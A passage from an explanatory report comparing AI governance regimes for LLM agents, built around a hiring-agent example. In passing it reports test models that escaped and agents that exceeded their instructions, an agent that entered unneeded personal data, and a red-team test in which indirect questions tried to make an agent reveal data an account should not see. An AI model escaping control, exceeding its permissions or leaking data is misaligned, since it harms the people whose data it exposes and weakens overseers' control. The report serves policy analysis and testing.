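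If the recruitment agent achieved a high accuracy score by rejecting everyone, a separate count of false negatives would reveal it. But NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A company that accepts a 10 per cent rate of wrongful rejections, documents its reasons and monitors the rate could still be following the framework. NIST does not certify organisations, and they do not have to show their results to outsiders.

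Other laws can give the framework legal weight. Under a Texas act in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 companion to the framework. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect in regulated sectors such as finance. An American bank might therefore require the software company to follow the framework before buying the agent.

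### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST wrote its framework before companies widely sold LLM agents. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026) argues that companies may hold back from using agents if they lack confidence in the agents' reliability. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three pillars: industry-led standards, open protocols through which agents communicate, and research on security and identity.

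Most of what NIST has published on agents since then concerns security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers a consultation that CAISI opened in January. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They thought established cybersecurity practices still applied but needed adapting, and they wanted guidance, shared information and standards from the government. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December.

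Work on identity bears more directly on accountability. If the recruitment agent uses a recruiter's own login, the applicant database records every action under the recruiter's name, and an investigator cannot tell whether the recruiter or the agent rejected the payroll specialist. An agent with its own identity leaves separate entries. NIST issued a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation early in the year, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST blog series on the subject in October.

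NIST has also responded to agents that exceed their instructions with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published with NSA and CISA. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. The guidance covers incidents like the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models and contains ten voluntary practices for developers, including keeping evidence, shutting down the activity and notifying the government.

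Ten months of work have produced consultations, drafts and voluntary advice, mostly about attackers, identity and incidents. An employer who wants to know whether an agent would choose the same shortlist twice still has to rely on the general framework of 2023. A separate NIST project may eventually help with testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers would find it harder to train for this test than for a public benchmark, but a model's grade would still not show how well a particular agent ranks applicants.

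### American state laws and federal bills

The United States has no general federal AI law, but several states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large ones face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

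SB 53 would not help the rejected payroll specialist, because it covers catastrophic risks and binds only the model developer. California's employment rules would help her more. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated hiring decisions for at least four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can also count in a discrimination case.

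New York City goes further on public evidence. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

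If the recruitment agent shortlists 2 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may keep using the agent. The published figure could still give an applicant reason to suspect discrimination. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or the consistency of the results.

Congress is considering stricter rules for the developers of advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act lacks binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a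 discussion draft, would make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. That could give a company such as Hugging Face a claim that it would not have under the EU's product liability rules.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has written much more detailed guidance on agents than the United States has. It has no law specifically on AI (Haylock, 2026, *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*), though its data protection law applies to AI systems that use personal data. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital and media sectors, published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January and an expanded version on 20 May. The framework is voluntary, but the legal news site Conventus Law points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

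Singapore's framework covers four areas: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA addresses it to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, while the AI Act gives most of the technical duties to the provider. Under Singapore's framework, an organisation that buys an agent has to obtain what it needs from the vendor by contract, such as performance guarantees and access to logs. A large organisation can probably negotiate this, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

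**Limits on agents' powers.** IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). An employer could limit the recruitment agent's action-space by letting it read CVs but not delete them, and limit its autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure in which it checks that every page has loaded before it assigns a score.

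IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces, such as not giving the agent a deletion tool, to instructions to the model. It also recommends giving every agent a unique identity linked to a responsible person, team or supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos matched its AI agent's autonomy to risk. It scored internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It has no role in the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

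IMDA recommends human approval before an agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as sending communications. Under this recommendation, a person would approve a rejection email before the agent sends it, which the AI Act does not require.

In January IMDA advised organisations to audit their human oversight regularly but did not explain how. The May version adds two indicators, the share of decisions that people override and the time they take over each one. An audit using these indicators would flag the recruiter who approved 390 rejections in 50 seconds, or about an eighth of a second each.

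Override rates are harder to interpret. IMDA warns that a low rate may mean people are approving everything without thinking. But if six of the 390 rejections are wrongful, even a perfect recruiter would override only 1.5 per cent. The employer would still need to plant errors to find out whether a low rate reflects a good agent or an inattentive recruiter.

X0PA, a recruitment software company, contributed a case study similar to the Lyon example. Its agents match and rank candidates, but people approve the shortlist and the final choice. X0PA trains customers to expect mistakes with unusual career paths, the weakness that caused the Lyon agent's drift. The case study describes these checkpoints but doesn't report how often recruiters disagree with the agents or how often the agents are wrong, so an outsider can't tell whether the checkpoints work.

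### What Singapore expects companies to test

IMDA wants organisations to test four things before deployment: whether the agent completes the task accurately, whether it follows the rules and asks for approval when it should, whether it uses its tools correctly, and how it handles errors and unusual cases. Correct tool use means choosing the right tools and using them with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order. The agent that screened the payroll specialist would fail the tool-use test even if it shortlisted her, because it scored her CV before reading both pages.

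IMDA also recommends repeating tests to check that "the same inputs and contexts render consistent outputs". This is closer to a demand for repeatable behaviour than anything in Article 15 of the AI Act, although IMDA does not specify how many runs to make or how similar the results must be.

The framework's examples show why testers should examine an agent's steps as well as its result. Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, including one that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, this agent entered personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes assumed it should include all the information it had. Testers could check this explanation by changing the instructions and seeing whether the agent stops entering the unnecessary details.

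Tests also have to continue after release. The May version recommends reviewing an agent whenever its model, tools or business setting changes, or its performance worsens. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop small changes from having large effects in complex systems. A review for worse performance could catch the Lyon agent's drift, provided the employer had measured its performance at the start and decided how large a decline would trigger a review.

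IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) provides more detailed test methods. It is for language model applications in general and covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents when it launched the agentic framework, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) in its announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

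IMDA says in the kit that no baseline can apply to every application and that each organisation must set its own thresholds. For hiring, it suggests deciding whether it matters more to avoid missing good candidates or to avoid putting forward weak ones. Article 9 of the AI Act also leaves such choices to the company.

IMDA's figures for the size of a test are at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. These samples are enough to find common faults but cannot support strong claims about reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, an application that passes all 50 prompts could still fail as often as about 6 per cent of the time, and one that passes all 200 could fail as often as about 1.5 per cent of the time.

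For rare failures, IMDA's own estimate is too low. In a footnote, it puts the number of prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence at roughly 10,000. With independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts. A company that relied on the footnote would greatly overestimate what a clean result proves.

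### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, provides software for these tests. Its *Resource Library* describes AI Verify, which combines technical tests with a checklist of an organisation's processes, and Project Moonshot, which tests language models and applications built on them. The foundation has also published tables that match AI Verify's checks to NIST's framework and to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that sells in several countries can reuse much of its paperwork.

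Moonshot's output can look more definite than it is. In an example from AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, based on an earlier version of the kit, the user chooses how many prompts to run, another language model judges the answers, and the software converts the final score into a grade from A to E. An A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 2,000, so a buyer should ask for the number of prompts and the underlying results.

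Singapore has also tried using outside testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot covering 17 applications in ten industries. The testers mostly relied on data specific to each application and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content of applications meant for outside users.

The foundation has continued the work in a "sandbox" that brings together companies and specialist testers. In one test, the consultancy Knovel logged in to a property company's agent under seven accounts with different access rights. It asked increasingly indirect questions about data that each account should not see, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. An employer could use the same method to check whether a recruiter can get an agent to reveal details of another department's applicants. Outside testing gives better evidence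 than self-assessment, but the scheme is voluntary, and the companies with the weakest agents have the least reason to join.

### The Council of Europe convention and ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike Singapore's documents, which address companies, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI addresses governments. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, too few had done so.

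Article 9 requires states to ensure accountability and responsibility for AI's harmful effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 12 is weaker, requiring measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. Each state chooses how to apply the convention to private companies, so a rejected applicant would depend on the law her government adopts. If the agent had discriminated against her, the most useful part of the convention for her would be its requirement that states provide remedies for human rights violations.

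ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from December 2023, covers the internal management of any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. The standard's controls include testing, monitoring and event logs. An independent certifier can confirm that the organisation's management system meets the standard.

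A certificate is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own word, but it covers the company rather than the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on wrongful rejections or on how much shortlists can vary. It also gives an auditor less to enforce than EN 18286, the EU's standard on quality management. EN 18286 ties quality to the AI Act's legal requirements, while ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets the organisation set its own objectives.

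### South Korea, China, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea has the law most like the AI Act. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and includes hiring among its "high-impact" uses. Companies that develop high-impact AI or offer products based on it must manage risks, arrange human supervision, keep records of their safety measures and, where technically feasible, be able to explain the AI's results. A software company that offers a hiring agent would have these duties, but an employer that only uses the agent may not.

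South Korea's sanctions are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that neglects its risk management can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. For a large company, these binding duties are therefore roughly as much of a deterrent as a voluntary code, though an official order could still harm its reputation.

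China regulates AI through several narrower laws. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make the provider of a service offered to the public responsible for the content it generates, and require some providers to pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical document for these assessments sets numerical thresholds, which European standards lack. Providers must test their services on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The test covers prohibited content, including political content, and does not measure how well an agent acts. It does show that a regulator can set a numerical threshold once it has decided what to measure.

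The recruitment agent would probably fall outside the 2023 measures if an employer used it only internally, but China's data protection law would still apply. That law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and it lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them or demand an explanation of it. The employer must assess the effects on people's data beforehand and keep the report for three years.

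Japan relies on companies to cooperate. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and advise companies, but it sets no fines. Separate voluntary guidelines for business divide responsibilities among developers, providers and business users. Neither would require the software company to prove that its agent is reliable.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. In 2023 the government gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, including robustness and accountability. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, stressed in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for how their AI agents use personal data.

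British data protection law is clearer than the EU's about when a decision counts as solely automated, which matters to the payroll specialist. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. A recruiter who approves 390 rejections in 50 seconds would hardly count as meaningfully involved, so the applicant could contest the decision and ask for a person to reconsider it.

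### Voluntary guidance or binding law

Speed is the best argument for voluntary frameworks. Singapore's IMDA revised its guidance on agents after four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies. The European standards bodies took almost three and a half years to get from the Commission's first request to the first citation of a standard under the AI Act. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the European bodies, because a text without legal effect needs no vote among national bodies and nobody will challenge it in court. But agents change quickly, and guidance that arrives three years late may describe products that companies no longer sell.

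Voluntary guidance can also be more specific than law. IMDA can recommend measuring how long people take to approve an agent's actions, and drop the advice if it proves useless. A law requiring the same measure would have to define it for hospitals, banks and employers alike, and some companies would game the measure by telling staff to wait ten seconds before approving an action.

The weakness of a voluntary framework is that the people most exposed to an agent's mistakes have no say in whether a company follows it. An employer can refuse to buy a hiring agent without test results, but job applicants cannot refuse to be ranked by it. Neither NIST's nor IMDA's framework gives applicants a right to see the test results or complain about them. The AI Agent Index suggests that most developers publish little about their safety tests when disclosure is voluntary.

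Passing a law does not guarantee protection. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for the documents that New York City's hiring law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but employers decide for themselves whether it applies, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. South Korea's small fines and the EU's postponed duties are further reasons not to assume that a binding law protects people.

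Still, only law can give the applicant a right to an explanation, a regulator to complain to or access to evidence in court. Voluntary guidance has worked better so far for choosing tests, and legislators can use it without copying it into a statute, as Texas does by making compliance with NIST's framework part of a legal defence. Such a defence should depend on test results that an authority can inspect. Otherwise a company could gain legal protection by documenting a lenient threshold and meeting it.

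| Framework | Legal force | Who must answer | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding since January 2026; small fines, with a grace period | Companies that develop AI or offer AI products | Risk management and safety documents |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Published risk framework, model reports, incident reports |
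| New York City's Local Law 144 | Binding; enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly independent bias audit with a public summary |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding since August 2023 | Providers of public services | Security assessment for some services |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Records of compliance; safeguards for automated decisions |
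| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Governments | Reports by states on how they apply it |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Law without fines | Companies, through a duty to cooperate | No fixed test evidence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | The certified organisation | Management records and audits |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; a possible defence in Texas | The organisation's own executives | Documented tests, with no duty to disclose them |
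| Singapore's agentic framework and Starter Kit | Voluntary | The organisation that deploys the agent | Recommended tests, logs and audits of oversight |
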